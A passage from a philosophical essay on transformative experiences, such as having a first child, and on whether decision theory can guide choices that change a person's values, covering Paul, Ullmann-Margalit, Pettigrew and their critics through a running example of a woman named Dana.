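# Transformative experiences and unforeseeable changes in values

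## Values, expected utility and two kinds of transformation

A woman named Dana is deciding whether to have her first child. She likes her work and gives most of her energy to it. Having watched friends become parents, she expects that a child would change what she cares about. Her work would probably matter less to her, and the child would matter more than almost anything. She does not currently want to care less about her work, and she cannot tell whether that is a reason not to have the child or just a preference that parents lose.

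Philosophers call an experience transformative when it teaches a person something she could learn in no other way and also changes her core preferences. This sense of the term comes from a 2014 book by the philosopher L. A. Paul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes two predecessors: David Lewis, who wrote about knowledge that only experience can give, and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about decisions so large that they change the desires of the people who make them. Paul argued that nobody can rationally decide whether to have such an experience in the ordinary way, by weighing the expected value of what it would be like. Philosophers and decision theorists have answered her in several incompatible ways.

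### Preferences, credences and expected utility

A preference is a comparison. Dana prefers a quiet weekend to a party if she wants the quiet weekend more, and she is indifferent between them if she wants both equally. Decision theorists usually assume that a rational agent can rank any two options, and that if she prefers a house to a flat and a flat to a caravan, she also prefers the house to the caravan. Real people violate both assumptions. When preferences do satisfy them, along with some further conditions, a utility function can represent those preferences. It assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and she prefers one outcome to another exactly when its number is higher.

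Most choices also involve uncertainty, so the theory needs a measure of belief. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone who is 40 per cent sure of rain has a credence of 0.4 in rain. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. On the standard theory, a rational agent picks an option with the highest expected utility.

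Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), illustrate the calculation with an application to a university. Let the application be Dana's. Her credence that the university would accept her is 0.4. Applying and getting in has a utility of 20 for her, applying and failing has −10 because of the wasted effort, and not applying has 0. So:

Expected utility of applying = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 8 − 6 = 2

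Expected utility of not applying = 0

She should apply. Suppose she then hears that the university has cut its places, and her credence falls to 0.3. The sum becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, so she should not apply, although she wants the degree as much as before. Suppose instead that her credence stays at 0.4 but she has a child, after which getting the degree has a utility of only 10 for her. The sum is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, so again she should not apply, this time because she wants the degree less. Decision theory has a settled treatment of changing credences. Its treatment of changing utilities is much less developed, since for most of its history its practitioners assumed that preferences stay fixed. The difficulty is greatest for an agent who foresees the change and has to choose before it happens.

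The rest of this discussion depends on the meaning of "preference". Many economists have used the word as shorthand for patterns in what people choose. Strohmaier and Messerli instead take preferences to be mental states that cause choices, and Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, likewise assumes that utility corresponds to something psychologically real, such as the strength of a person's preferences. Dana thinks of her change as a change in herself, which fits the psychological reading, whereas on the economists' reading it would only be a change in what she chooses.

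### Learning what something is like, and coming to want other things

A person undergoes an epistemic transformation when an experience teaches them something they could learn only by having it, typically what the experience is like. Paul explains this with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and the human eye. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Paul adds that Mary could not have known beforehand whether red would delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

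Durian is a fruit that people tend either to love or to despise. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who tastes it for the first time learns both what it is like and how she values it, neither of which she could have learned from other people's descriptions. She has undergone an epistemic transformation but is otherwise much the same person, with the same friends and ambitions.

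A personal transformation is a change in a person's core preferences, goals or point of view. It can happen without any striking new experience. For example, a man who spends twenty years in one town and one job might want promotion at the start, but a garden and free evenings by the end. He might never have had a new kind of experience in that time, or be able to say when he changed. A slow transformation is not always merely personal, though. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up gradually, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a love that begins with coffee and dinner. No single step is transformative, but decades later the couple can see that they could not have imagined such a bond, and that it has remade their plans.

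Parenthood is Paul's central example of both transformations occurring together. She argues that nobody without a child has had an experience similar enough to seeing and caring for their own newborn to project what it would be like, so Dana's position is roughly that of Mary before she sees red. Even looking after a niece is not similar enough. For many people, having a child also reorders what they care about. Paul lists questions that a prospective parent cannot answer: whether she will care less about her career, put the child's welfare above her own, love her partner more or less, or still love her cat as much. Paul grants that parenthood does not transform everybody personally, but holds that a person cannot know whether it will transform her until she has a child. If that is right, Dana's confidence that she will change goes beyond her evidence, however many friends she has watched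 become parents.

The two kinds of transformation cause different problems for the calculation. If Dana cannot know what having a child would be like, and its value to her depends on that, then she is missing one of the utilities she needs. If having a child would change her core preferences, she might know all the utilities and still have a problem, because there would be two sets of them, one for Dana now and one for Dana as a mother. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, asks whether a person should then decide by her past, present or transformed preferences.

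### How new knowledge changes preferences

The phrase "changed values" can refer to several different events. New knowledge can alter a person's preferences in at least four ways, which differ in how much of the person they change.

Often only the means change. A woman buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. When she stops believing it she stops preferring that toothpaste, and all along she wanted sound teeth. Strohmaier and Messerli call her preference for the toothpaste derived. A fundamental preference, by contrast, is one that does not rest on any other preference, the point at which a person pressed for reasons can only say that she likes one thing better. Richard Jeffrey's model of 1977, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, gives an exact form to changes that come from belief alone. Let U(X) be the average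 utility of all the possible worlds in which X is true, weighted by their probabilities. When the agent comes to accept a proposition A, her new utility for X is

U_A(X) = U(A ∩ X)

that is, the utility she used to assign to X and A being true together. The utilities of the individual possible worlds never move. It follows that, in principle, an agent of this kind could have read her later preferences off her earlier ones, by asking herself what she would want if A turned out to be true.

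A person can also find out how good something is. The woman who tastes durian and loves it already wanted pleasant food, but she has learned something a friend could not have told her. People can make such discoveries without tasting anything new. The philosopher David Sobel, whom Villiger quotes, wrote in 1994 of experiences after which people see the point of facts they already knew, having been "dead to the import that we now find in them." It is not obvious whether to count this as a change of values. The woman may have discovered a utility that durian already had for her, or there may have been no such number until she tasted the fruit. This matters to Dana, because on the first description she would be learning what she already cares about.

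Other experiences cause new basic desires or remove old ones. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a sociable person who receives a letter about the death of someone she loved and afterwards no longer cares for company. The letter contains information, as in the toothpaste case, but the news causes the change without giving her a reason to enjoy parties less, much as an illness might. Jeffrey's formula cannot describe this change, because the utilities of the possible worlds themselves have shifted.

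Some economists have doubted that this ever happens. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that tastes are stable and the same for everyone, and that apparent changes in them come from changes in prices and information. In their model, the heroin addict has always wanted euphoria, which grows more costly to produce, and the follower of fashion has always wanted social distinction. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that the existence of such a model does not make it the best explanation. If preferences are states of mind, they are in the nervous system, which heroin acts on, so it would be surprising if heroin left the basic ones unchanged. They expect growing up and pregnancy to change basic preferences too, in healthy people. And the hidden constant desires that Stigler and Becker must assume can be as arbitrary as the changes of taste they want to avoid. This seems right, at least for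 cases like Dana's. One could always say that she has wanted "fulfilment" throughout and that a child changes what produces it, but a desire so loosely defined would explain any change.

Finally, the thing a person values may turn out not to exist, or to be several things rather than one. A child who wants above all to please Father Christmas learns that Father Christmas does not exist. A man who wants to live among "his people" discovers that those who share his language, those who share his religion and those who would take him in are different groups. Both still have their old preferences, but the child's no longer refers to anything, and the man's could refer to any of several groups. Writers on artificial agents say that a machine faces an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in terms of a picture of the world that it has since replaced.

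Loss of religious belief could be any of these. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish two believers who behave alike. One has a basic desire to do good, and obeys God's commands because she believes that God commands the good. The other has a basic desire to obey God, and does good because God commands it. If both lose their faith, the first keeps her basic values but needs new guidance on how to serve them; perhaps she stops fasting but still gives to the poor. The second has lost the object of her basic desire. She may still assign a high utility to doing what God commands, but she no longer gives any credence to there being such commands, so all her options are equal as far as that desire is concerned. Or she may find that "serving God" had been a name for several things that came together, among them decent conduct, the company of the congregation and a settled attitude to death, and she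 has to work out which of them she wants separately.

The other two ways apply just as easily. A man who dreaded life without prayer may leave his church and find that such a life is good, or that it is emptier than he feared. Either way he has learned how good that life is. The break may also simply change him. He might stop loving choral music, which he had loved for its own sake and not as a form of worship, or develop a new appetite for argument. In every case his neighbours see only that he no longer goes to church, and he may not be sure himself what happened. All four can happen to the same person in the same year.

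Parenthood also mixes these kinds of change. If Dana has a child, she will start to prefer streets near a good school, which is a change of means. She will also learn what it is like to hold her own newborn, and she will probably acquire a basic concern for that particular child. When her friends say they care about different things now, they may mean any of these changes.

### What a person might endorse in advance

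Dana is asking whether she can rationally approve of the change before it happens. Someone may give this approval, called advance endorsement, to one thing and withhold it from another.

She might endorse undergoing the change, but this commits her to very little about the values she would end up with. She could want a child for her partner's sake, or out of curiosity about a large part of human life, and regard her fading interest in work as a loss worth accepting.

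She might endorse acting on the later values once she has them, yet not want the change itself. Marcus Arvan, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), mentions people who develop new preferences after suddenly becoming poor. Those preferences may be rational in their new situation, though it would have been better for them never to have become poor. A person who foresaw such a fall could sensibly hope to avoid it and also hope that, if it came, she would live by the preferences that suited it. Someone can also foresee a change in values and refuse to give the later values any authority. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who is due to inherit a fortune and expects that he may lose his ideals once he is wealthy. He tells his wife to regard him, if that happens, as having ceased to exist.

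Judging the later values to be better is a stronger commitment. If Dana believes that parents see something about what matters that she cannot yet see, she thinks of the change as an improvement. If she believes only that they care about different things, she may still have a child and expect to act as a parent does, without thinking that she is missing anything now.

Finally, she might approve of the process that produces the new values, whatever they turn out to be. A student who goes to university hoping that argument and reading will change her mind approves in this way, since she cannot say in advance how it will change. A person can also welcome the result without approving of the process. Dana might be glad to become a devoted mother through years of looking after a child but appalled at a pill that would make her one overnight.

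All of these endorsements have to be given beforehand. A mother who says she would not have it any other way is speaking from values she gained by having the child, and Dana does not have those values yet. The main views on transformative choice disagree about which of them Dana can rationally give now, and on what grounds.

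## The view that such choices cannot be made by weighing expected value

On the most pessimistic view, Dana cannot work out beforehand whether having a child would be worth it, so she cannot endorse the change on the basis of such a calculation. Paul's 2014 book made this view famous, but Ullmann-Margalit had outlined a similar one in *Opting* in the mid-1980s, using a different argument.

### Small, middle-sized and big decisions

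In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) suggests that decision theory, like Newtonian physics, works for middle-sized cases but not for very small or very large ones. Taking one can of soup from a row of identical cans is a small decision. The shopper has no preference between the cans and therefore, Ullmann-Margalit argues, no reason to choose the one she takes, so she just picks one. The theory's failure does no harm in such cases.

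A big decision changes a person's core beliefs and desires, and she cannot take it back. Ullmann-Margalit calls such a decision "opting" when the person knows that she is making a big decision and the option she rejects continues to cast a shadow over her life. Dana is opting, because having a child would make her a parent for good, and if she doesn't have one, she may still wonder at sixty about the child she never had.

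Lives can change as much through converting or drifting. When a person converts, a new faith or passion takes hold of them. Following William James, Ullmann-Margalit also counts the loss of faith and sudden love or ambition as conversions, and she adds conversions into and out of communism, such as those of the writers Whittaker Chambers and Arthur Koestler. When a person drifts, events carry them along and they never knowingly make the big decision. For example, a man might take a temporary job abroad, renew the contract every year and notice at fifty that he has emigrated.

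Expected utility theory can handle choices about mortgages and job offers, but opting can change the preferences it relies on. Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had predicted, and was happy. She calls the man before the change Old Person and the man after it New Person. Old Person did not want New Person's preferences, but New Person is glad to have them. It is not clear whose opinion settles whether he opted well. Like Dana, he has two sets of utilities, and an expected utility calculation provides no way to choose between them.

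A person can justify her choice of career by appealing to her values, but if she is choosing her most basic values, appealing to them would be circular. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that people make their most fundamental choices without appealing to reasons.

She still thinks they can act reasonably by making the change smaller and easier to reverse. A couple unsure about marriage can live together first. This advice suits marriage better than parenthood, since people cannot have a child on a trial basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether a person could rationally take every small step towards a transformation that she could not rationally undergo all at once.

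### Paul's argument

The man who became boring knew how he would change, and his difficulty was deciding which preferences to use. Paul's main argument starts from what a person cannot know, so it would apply even to someone whose preferences never changed.

This view goes back to Jackson's case of Mary, who could not know what red is like until she saw it, and to David Lewis's example of Vegemite, an Australian spread he had never tasted. Jackson used Mary to attack physicalism, the doctrine that everything is physical, but Paul takes no side on that. Lewis held that no lessons, however thorough, could teach him what Vegemite tastes like. Being told that it somewhat resembles Marmite would help only if he had tasted Marmite.

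Paul argues that Mary cannot foresee the feelings that seeing red will cause. Even if somebody assured her that she would feel joy, she would not know what joy at the sight of red is like. Paul concludes that she cannot know how much seeing red would be worth to her.

Paul's book opens with a choice that puts the reader in Mary's position. Suppose that somebody offers to turn Dana into a vampire. Nothing in her life so far resembles being one, and the change would alter what she wants as well as what she knows. Paul thinks that the choice to become a parent has the same structure, though it is so familiar that people do not notice. Her argument, set out in steps, is this:

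1. A person chooses rationally when she picks the option with the highest expected value, at least approximately.
2. To estimate an option's expected value, she needs at least a rough value for each outcome that matters.
3. In choices like these, an outcome's value depends heavily on its subjective value, which is the value of living it and includes what it is like for the person who lives it.
4. She can rationally assign a subjective value to an outcome only by imagining what living it would be like.
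5. She cannot imagine this adequately unless she has had an experience of that kind.
6. Nobody has had an experience of that kind before becoming a vampire, or before having a first child.
7. So she cannot rationally assign a value to becoming a vampire or a parent.
8. So she cannot rationally accept or refuse either of them by weighing expected value.

The conclusion also applies to refusing such an experience. A woman who stays childless because she is sure she would have hated motherhood is also relying on a value she cannot know. She may be right, just as Mary might correctly guess that red will frighten her. Paul counts this as luck and compares the choice to taking the train because of an irrational belief that the plane will crash. The reasoning from the belief to the decision may be faultless, but the belief has no support.

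Decision theorists have rules for people who cannot say how probable the outcomes are, but these rules still require some idea of how good or bad each outcome would be. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and maximax picks the option whose best outcome is best. In Paul's example, a cautious diner at a restaurant somewhere in the American Midwest might use maximin and order the plain steak over the unusual seafood. She has eaten decent steak and bad seafood before, so she knows roughly how much she would mind each. Someone choosing for the first time between marmalade and Vegemite on her toast has no such values to put into the rule.

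The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested to Paul that the visitor could list the outcomes as "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting". Paul replies that these labels leave out how intense the pleasure or disgust would be. That is a good reply if the visitor wants to calculate expected value, which depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. It is less convincing against maximin, which requires only that she can rank the outcomes, and she can rank disgusting toast below marmalade without tasting Vegemite. This does not help Dana much, because the worst outcomes of having a child and of not having one are bad in such different ways that she would have to judge how bad each would be even to rank them.

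### Three assumptions

Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, stress that Paul's conclusion follows only if one accepts what she regards as our culture's paradigm of rational decision-making. Villiger divides that paradigm into three assumptions, and most of Paul's critics reject at least one of them.

The first is that utilities are real states of mind, which a person must consult when deliberating if her choice is to be rational. On the economists' reading of preference, Dana has only patterns of choice, which are consistent or inconsistent, and no utilities that she could fail to find. Someone who thinks utilities are real might still use decision theory only to assess choices, not to guide deliberation. Villiger imagines a person who resolves to start trying for a child if it rains on her next birthday. On this use of the theory, her choice is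 rational if having a child maximises her expected utility, even though her method of choosing is silly.

Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, argues that the troubling result comes from Paul's additional requirements rather than from decision theory itself. Suppose an ice-cream company introduces two flavours, Abracadabra and Zoolander, and a customer who has no idea what is in either prefers Zoolander. Standard decision theory permits her to act on that preference. Paul also requires that preferences rest on information about the outcomes. Friedman has some sympathy with this requirement. If a man's beliefs became perfectly consistent because a rock hit him on the head, few people would call him as rational as someone who had followed the evidence, and preferences may be similar. But the requirement still goes beyond the standard theory, which allows Dana to act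 on her wish for a child if she already strongly wants one.

People often deliberate in a less orderly way than weighing expected value would require. Ullmann-Margalit reports that the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth was halfway through a balance sheet about a job offer when she saw that it was "not coming out right" and that she would have to find some pluses for the other side. She seems to have realized what she wanted because the total annoyed her.

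The second assumption is that subjective value matters to the choice. Dana could set aside what parenthood would be like and consider everything else: the cost, her career, her parents' wish for a grandchild. Paul grants that people once had children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm, and that one can still choose on such grounds. But she thinks that a modern person who ignores her own future experience has given up the ordinary way of making this decision. She also argues that the missing value may be too large to ignore. Suppose Dana scores everything she can know about having a child at −5, compared with staying childless, and writes x for the unknown value of living it. Then:

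Value of having a child = −5 + x

If x could be anything from −100 to 100, she learns almost nothing from the −5. Paul says the unknown value might "swamp" the known ones. This does not happen in every choice. If the Australian authorities paid foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, a visitor could reasonably take the money without caring about the taste.

Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, doubts that Paul's notion of subjective value is one clear thing. It might depend on the person's own responses, so that a vampire's life has value for Dana to the extent that she would enjoy what it is like. She then needs to know only how likely she is to enjoy it and how much, not what it is like. Or the felt qualities of a life might count whether or not she enjoys them. Bykvist thinks that hardly anybody assesses lives this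 way. He imagines a man whose crystal ball tells him how happy and wealthy he would be as a father, how pleasant he would find it and how happy the child would be, but who still cannot assess the prospect because he does not know its exact texture. Bykvist calls such people "texture fetishists". The name is a little unfair, since a person can want to know what her days would be like without wanting every detail. But the example does show that most of what people worry about when they consider parenthood is not texture.

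The third assumption, that Dana must find the subjective value by imagining the outcome, looks doubtful given what Paul herself says. Suppose that a perfect duplicate of Dana has a child and reports back. Paul holds that the report probably would not teach Dana what motherhood is like. But she grants that if the duplicate told Dana what values to assign to the outcomes, Dana could use a decision-theoretic model. So Dana could know the values without being able to imagine motherhood, and her problem is that she lacks a sufficiently reliable informant. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that people can estimate such values in advance from ordinary evidence, including an experience's resemblance to familiar ones. Paul replies that a choice based on other people's reports would not be authentic, because Dana would not be making it from her own point of view.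 Paul (2019) compares Dana to a man blind from birth, who might learn that green will be his favourite colour and still not know what seeing green is like.

Friedman challenges the imagining requirement with the example of a shark attack. Friedman takes Paul to agree that someone who has never been attacked can rationally prefer to avoid an attack, even without knowing exactly what it would be like. She might be a rare person who would find it ecstatic, but nobody gives that possibility any weight. If rough knowledge is enough here, it is hard to see why it should not be enough for parenthood. Paul could answer that the evidence consistently suggests shark attacks are bad, while parents' reports vary. That seems right, but the two cases then differ only in degree, and the argument was meant to show that no value could be assigned at all.

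### Different preferences, and unknown ones

Suppose Dana did somehow know exactly what being a mother would be like. She would still face the problem of Old Person and New Person, which Paul also raises. With invented numbers, her situation might be this:

| | Staying childless | Having a child |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's preferences now | 10 | 4 |
| Her preferences as a mother | 2 | 12 |

The numbers can be compared only within a row. She should stay childless according to her present preferences, but have the child according to the preferences she would have as a mother. Whichever she chooses, she will probably approve of it afterwards, provided that staying childless leaves her preferences unchanged. Paul mentions sociological evidence that parents do come to value an outcome that went against their earlier preferences.

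Paul's prospective parent is worse off than the table suggests. She cannot fill in the second row, because what she will come to care about depends on what having her own child is like for her. The man who feared becoming boring could at least go by his friends, whom he turned out to resemble. Not knowing one's later preferences also affects more of the calculation than not knowing what an experience is like. When only the experience was unknown, Dana could still assign a value to her income and her career. Villiger points out that if her preferences may change unpredictably, she may be unable to assign those values either, since she does not know how much income or career will matter to her later.

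As Bykvist notes, Paul says comparatively little about this problem in the book, and most of the early debate about her work concerned the unknown experience. But changed preferences are harder to deal with by gathering information. With more evidence, Dana might be able to fill in the second row and still not know which row to use.

### Choosing the revelation

Paul proposes that Dana can still choose rationally whether to have a child if she asks a different question, namely whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become. Paul calls the value of this discovery revelatory value, and it does not depend on whether the experience turns out well. Dana can rationally have a child if she wants the discovery, and rationally refuse if she would rather not make it. The same holds for becoming a vampire. Because Dana would be acting on a preference she has now about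 her own future, Paul can claim that her decision is both rational and authentic. The choice would also be a modest kind of advance endorsement, since Dana would approve of undergoing the change without judging that her later values were better.

The proposal works well for small choices but is harder to accept for large ones. Bykvist agrees that a curious person who can safely try durian, with nothing else at stake, may sensibly ask only whether she wants to know how it tastes. But a man who said he had joined a war to find out how fighting felt would sound frivolous and self-absorbed, and so would a woman who said she had a child to find out what it was like. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Paul might treat this as a moral complaint that applies equally to someone who has a child for her own happiness. That is a fair defence, but critics also have three objections that do not rest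 on the child's interests.

If an unknown subjective value can swamp Dana's known reasons, it can swamp revelatory value as well. Suppose that the discovery is worth 8 to her. Then:

Value of having a child = −5 + 8 + x

The unknown x may still be anything from −100 to 100, so Dana can no more decide from the 8 than she could from the −5. Villiger reports that nobody has yet explained why revelatory value should be an exception. Paul could say that Dana is no longer adding up values, because she has replaced the old question with a new one. But then Dana would be leaving out what Paul thought might matter most.

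Critics also ask what kind of value the value of revelation is. If it is the value of how the discovery feels, Dana cannot know it beforehand, for the same reason that she cannot know the value of being a parent. Paul might answer that discoveries feel much the same whatever one discovers. But Bykvist, who has done both, says that learning how Vegemite tastes was quite unlike learning what being a parent is like. Paul might instead say that discoveries are alike in the respects that matter, so Dana can extrapolate from earlier ones. But then Dana could extrapolate to parenthood itself, since she has probably known sleeplessness, strong attachment and devotion to someone vulnerable, and she would not need to appeal to the value of revelation.

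On the alternative reading, revelatory value has nothing to do with how discovery feels, and Dana simply wants to know. Bykvist finds this much more natural. People who are curious about durian want to know its taste, and do not care how it feels to know it. Some of them expect it to be awful and want to show that they can stand it. But revelatory value is then one more known consideration for Dana to weigh against money and morality, and Paul has already argued that such considerations cannot settle the matter. This seems the most damaging of the three objections, because it leaves Paul no good way to explain what the proposal is about.

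The last objection is that the proposal gives no guidance for choosing between two transformative options. Someone deciding whether to become a soldier or a doctor will discover something either way. If she wants revelation for its own sake, she has no reason to prefer one discovery to the other, and if she prefers one because of what she expects to find, she is relying on knowledge that Paul says she lacks. The philosopher Agnes Callard makes a similar complaint, and proposes instead that people work their way towards values they only partly grasp. The objection may apply to parenthood too. Paul says that remaining childless has effects as dramatic as having a child, and Dana has not yet lived the later decades of a childless life. If that life would also be a revelation, then wanting to discover something gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

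### What remains if the proposal fails

Refuting the proposal does not answer the eight-step argument, which does not depend on it. If anything, it makes Paul's position bleaker, because Dana loses the one method that promised to be both rational and authentic. Dana could still choose on moral grounds or for the sake of other people, and Paul accepts that the argument may push people to do so.

Paul also draws a lesson about honesty, which holds if her argument does. Some studies find that parents are on average less satisfied with their lives than people without children, though Paul admits that the evidence is mixed. In her view, a father who hears this and says he always knew he would be an exception is rationalising. She applies the same reasoning to people who cannot have children and grieve because they believe parenthood would have been the best life for them. She calls that response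 not rational, but says it need not be wrong, blameworthy or subjectively unreasonable. This consequence is the hardest to accept, and it depends entirely on the claim that no evidence could support their belief. The cases of the shark and the duplicate suggest that this claim is the weakest part of the argument.

Someone who rejects the eight steps still faces a more general difficulty. Bykvist places Paul's cases among those in which a person knows that an act may have consequences she cannot yet conceive. Decision theorists study these cases as awareness growth, and most of them have nothing to do with feelings. For example, a government that funds research may know that the research will lead to technologies for which nobody yet has the concepts. Ordinary expected utility theory starts from a complete list of possible outcomes, which such a government cannot write. Whether Dana can list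 every possible outcome, and is unsure only which will occur, is a separate question from whether she can imagine motherhood.

Ullmann-Margalit's problem arises even without the assumptions that experiences have a special value and that people can assess them only in imagination. The man who was afraid of becoming boring had good evidence about his later preferences and predicted them correctly, but he still had to decide whether his existing preferences or his later ones should count.

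## The view that transformation is ordinary uncertainty

Dana could decide whether to apply to university without knowing whether she would get in, and several of Paul's critics think she can decide whether to become a mother in the same way. She does not know how much she would value being a mother, so they think she should list the possibilities, judge how likely each one is and calculate the expected value of each option. They see having a first child as a hard choice made on unusually poor evidence, to which ordinary decision theory still applies.

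### Knowing that an experience is good without knowing what it is like

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. Entry is free, and the experience inside is so rare that almost certainly no customer has had it before. All of the thousands who have tried it say they greatly valued it. Mary reads about this in her black-and-white room. She has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, and it would be rational for her to go in if she could.

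What an experience is like is therefore distinct from how good it is for the person who has it. Mary might prefer the taste of sugar to the taste of salt while her prison guard prefers salt. Like Friedman's shark attack, the Mystery Closet is a counterexample to Paul's imagining requirement.

People can also learn how good an experience is by watching others. Nobody knows what it is like to be a dog, but anyone can see that a dog chasing a ball along a beach is enjoying itself. Similar experiences also provide evidence. Someone who hears that Vegemite is intensely salty, and who has always hated anchovies and soy sauce, has good reason to avoid it. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves seeing children develop, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant tasks, has some evidence about how he would value parenthood, even if he cannot fully know what having his own child is like.

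Paul accepts part of this. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa report that she agreed, in personal communication, that Mary can rationally rely on the customers of the Mystery Closet. She thinks the special difficulty comes when people differ widely in how much they value an experience, as parents do. But disagreement among people who have had an experience is a different problem from being unable to imagine it. A woman walking home under a grey sky knows what getting wet and staying dry are like, but not which will happen. Paul's would-be vampire does not know whether she will relish chicken blood or find it disgusting, and that is partly the same kind of ignorance, which decision theory has always dealt with.

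The argument would also prove too much, because almost any choice carries some chance of an experience the person has never had, and decision theory would then fail almost everywhere. Suppose Mary leaves her room and somebody asks her on a date. There is a small chance that accepting will eventually lead to her having a child. To calculate the value of accepting, she has to put a value on being a mother, which Paul says she cannot do. Paul has since restricted her argument to choices with high stakes. I doubt that this helps with the date, because it might lead to her having a child, which is as momentous as any outcome.

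### Putting credences on one's own utilities

Parents, unlike the customers of the Mystery Closet, do not all agree, so Dana needs a way to use mixed reports. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) provides one, which Pettigrew calls fine-graining.

An ordinary decision problem lists the ways the world might be. For someone applying to adopt, the application might succeed or fail. Fine-graining divides these possibilities further, according to what the person's own utilities turn out to be. Dana would proceed like this:

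1. She lists the utility functions she might turn out to have, u₁, u₂ and so on.
2. For each one, she adds to the description of the world the statement that this function is hers. The utility of an act A in a state S then needs no imagination, because it is fixed by the description:

   U(A and S and "my utility function is uᵢ") = uᵢ(A and S)

3. She gives each possibility a credence, based on evidence such as what parents report.
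4. She calculates the expected utility in the usual way.

Pettigrew uses three candidate utilities for being a parent: −12, 3 and 10. He supposes that 30 per cent of parents value it at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10, and that the prospective parent sets her credences to match. If Dana is certain of being able to have a child, then:

Expected utility of having a child = 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −3.6 + 1.8 + 1 = −0.8

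If staying childless is worth 0 to her, she should stay childless. Seven in ten parents value parenthood positively, but the rest are unhappy enough to bring the average slightly below 0.

Dana has not imagined being a mother at any point. Pettigrew points out in *Transformative experience and decision theory* that Dana does not need to know what the possible experiences are, because the candidate utilities are only numbers. She can collect evidence about which of them is hers. This assumes that her list of utilities covers the possibilities, but there may be changes in values that nobody has conceived of.

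Utilities are harder to estimate than Pettigrew's example suggests. If a friend tells Dana that her baby is the best thing that ever happened to her, Dana still does not know where this falls on Dana's own scale, and a survey of life satisfaction does not measure utilities. In Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa's example, a pen pal tells Mary that durian is the "king of fruits", but it is hard to say how much pleasure that implies.

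Paul sometimes hints at a deeper objection, that Dana's utility for motherhood does not yet exist, so she has nothing to estimate. Pettigrew replies that this depends on what utilities are. If they measure how intense her pleasure would be, for example, there could already be a fact about that intensity that she has no way of knowing. Paul's cases of Mary and the durian support only the claim that people do not know their utilities for such experiences.

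### Whether a choice made on testimony is authentic

Paul allows that Dana could set up the calculation, but objects to where the credences come from. Someone choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream has usually tasted both, so she can imagine eating each and consult her own reaction. Dana would be relying on other people's reactions. Paul thinks this would alienate Dana from her own decision and leave her facing a future settled by "Big Data or Big Morality". Paul compares it to obeying a moral code without having made it one's own, or following a group without sharing its values.

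Pettigrew denies that these cases are alike. A woman who does whatever her community approves of is using its utilities in place of her own, whereas Dana would be using other parents' utilities to find out what hers are. Suppose Dana reads a survey in which 70 per cent of parents assign a high utility to being a parent, and she adopts a credence of 0.7 that she would too. If she then learned that the respondents' utilities differ drastically from hers in every other part of life, she would drop the estimate, because the survey would no longer be evidence about her own utilities. If she had simply been following the majority, the difference would not have mattered.

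Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa say that a person might decide from her own point of view either by imagining the outcomes from the inside or by aiming to satisfy her own preferences. Authenticity plausibly requires her to aim at her own preferences, but they see no reason why it should restrict how she finds out what would satisfy them.

In Paul's example, Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable, but she has one because she has learned from the evidence about other parents that it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre, but Paul's critics don't, because they think Anne has simply changed her mind in response to evidence. I think the example seems bizarre mostly because it assumes that a survey could outweigh what Anne knows about herself. If she had always expected to hate exercise, and then learned that nearly everybody like her who took it up had come to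 enjoy it, it would not be bizarre for her to try it.

Paul herself makes exceptions. According to Villiger, Paul thinks a person can refuse heroin rationally and authentically without imagining its effects, because science clearly shows that its long-term value would be negative. Paul calls this "reflective replacement". But the evidence about heroin comes from other people, as the evidence about parenthood does. If such evidence can support an authentic choice when it is strong, the problem with the evidence about parenthood seems to be that it is weak.

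Yet strong testimony does not always seem to be enough. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, adds witnesses to the vampire choice. Dracula makes the offer, and his charming minions all say that the choice is easy. They are as unanimous as the customers of the Mystery Closet, but most people would be much slower to take their advice, probably because the closet, in the story, leaves its customers' preferences alone, while the minions judge by preferences that the bite gave them. In another version, a vegetarian neighbour is bitten against her will and now loves being a vampire. She may be an excellent guide to how much Dana would enjoy being one, but not to which of Dana's two sets of utilities should count.

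### Being an exception to the statistics

Sarah Moss objects to the same credences for a different reason, and Pettigrew discusses her argument at length. Moss holds that credences, like ordinary beliefs, can amount to knowledge. Someone who knows that a biased coin has a 60 per cent objective chance of landing heads can know that heads is 60 per cent likely. Someone who gets the same figure from an expert who made it up does not know this, even though the figure is correct. Moss also holds that a credence gives a person a reason to act only if it amounts to knowledge.

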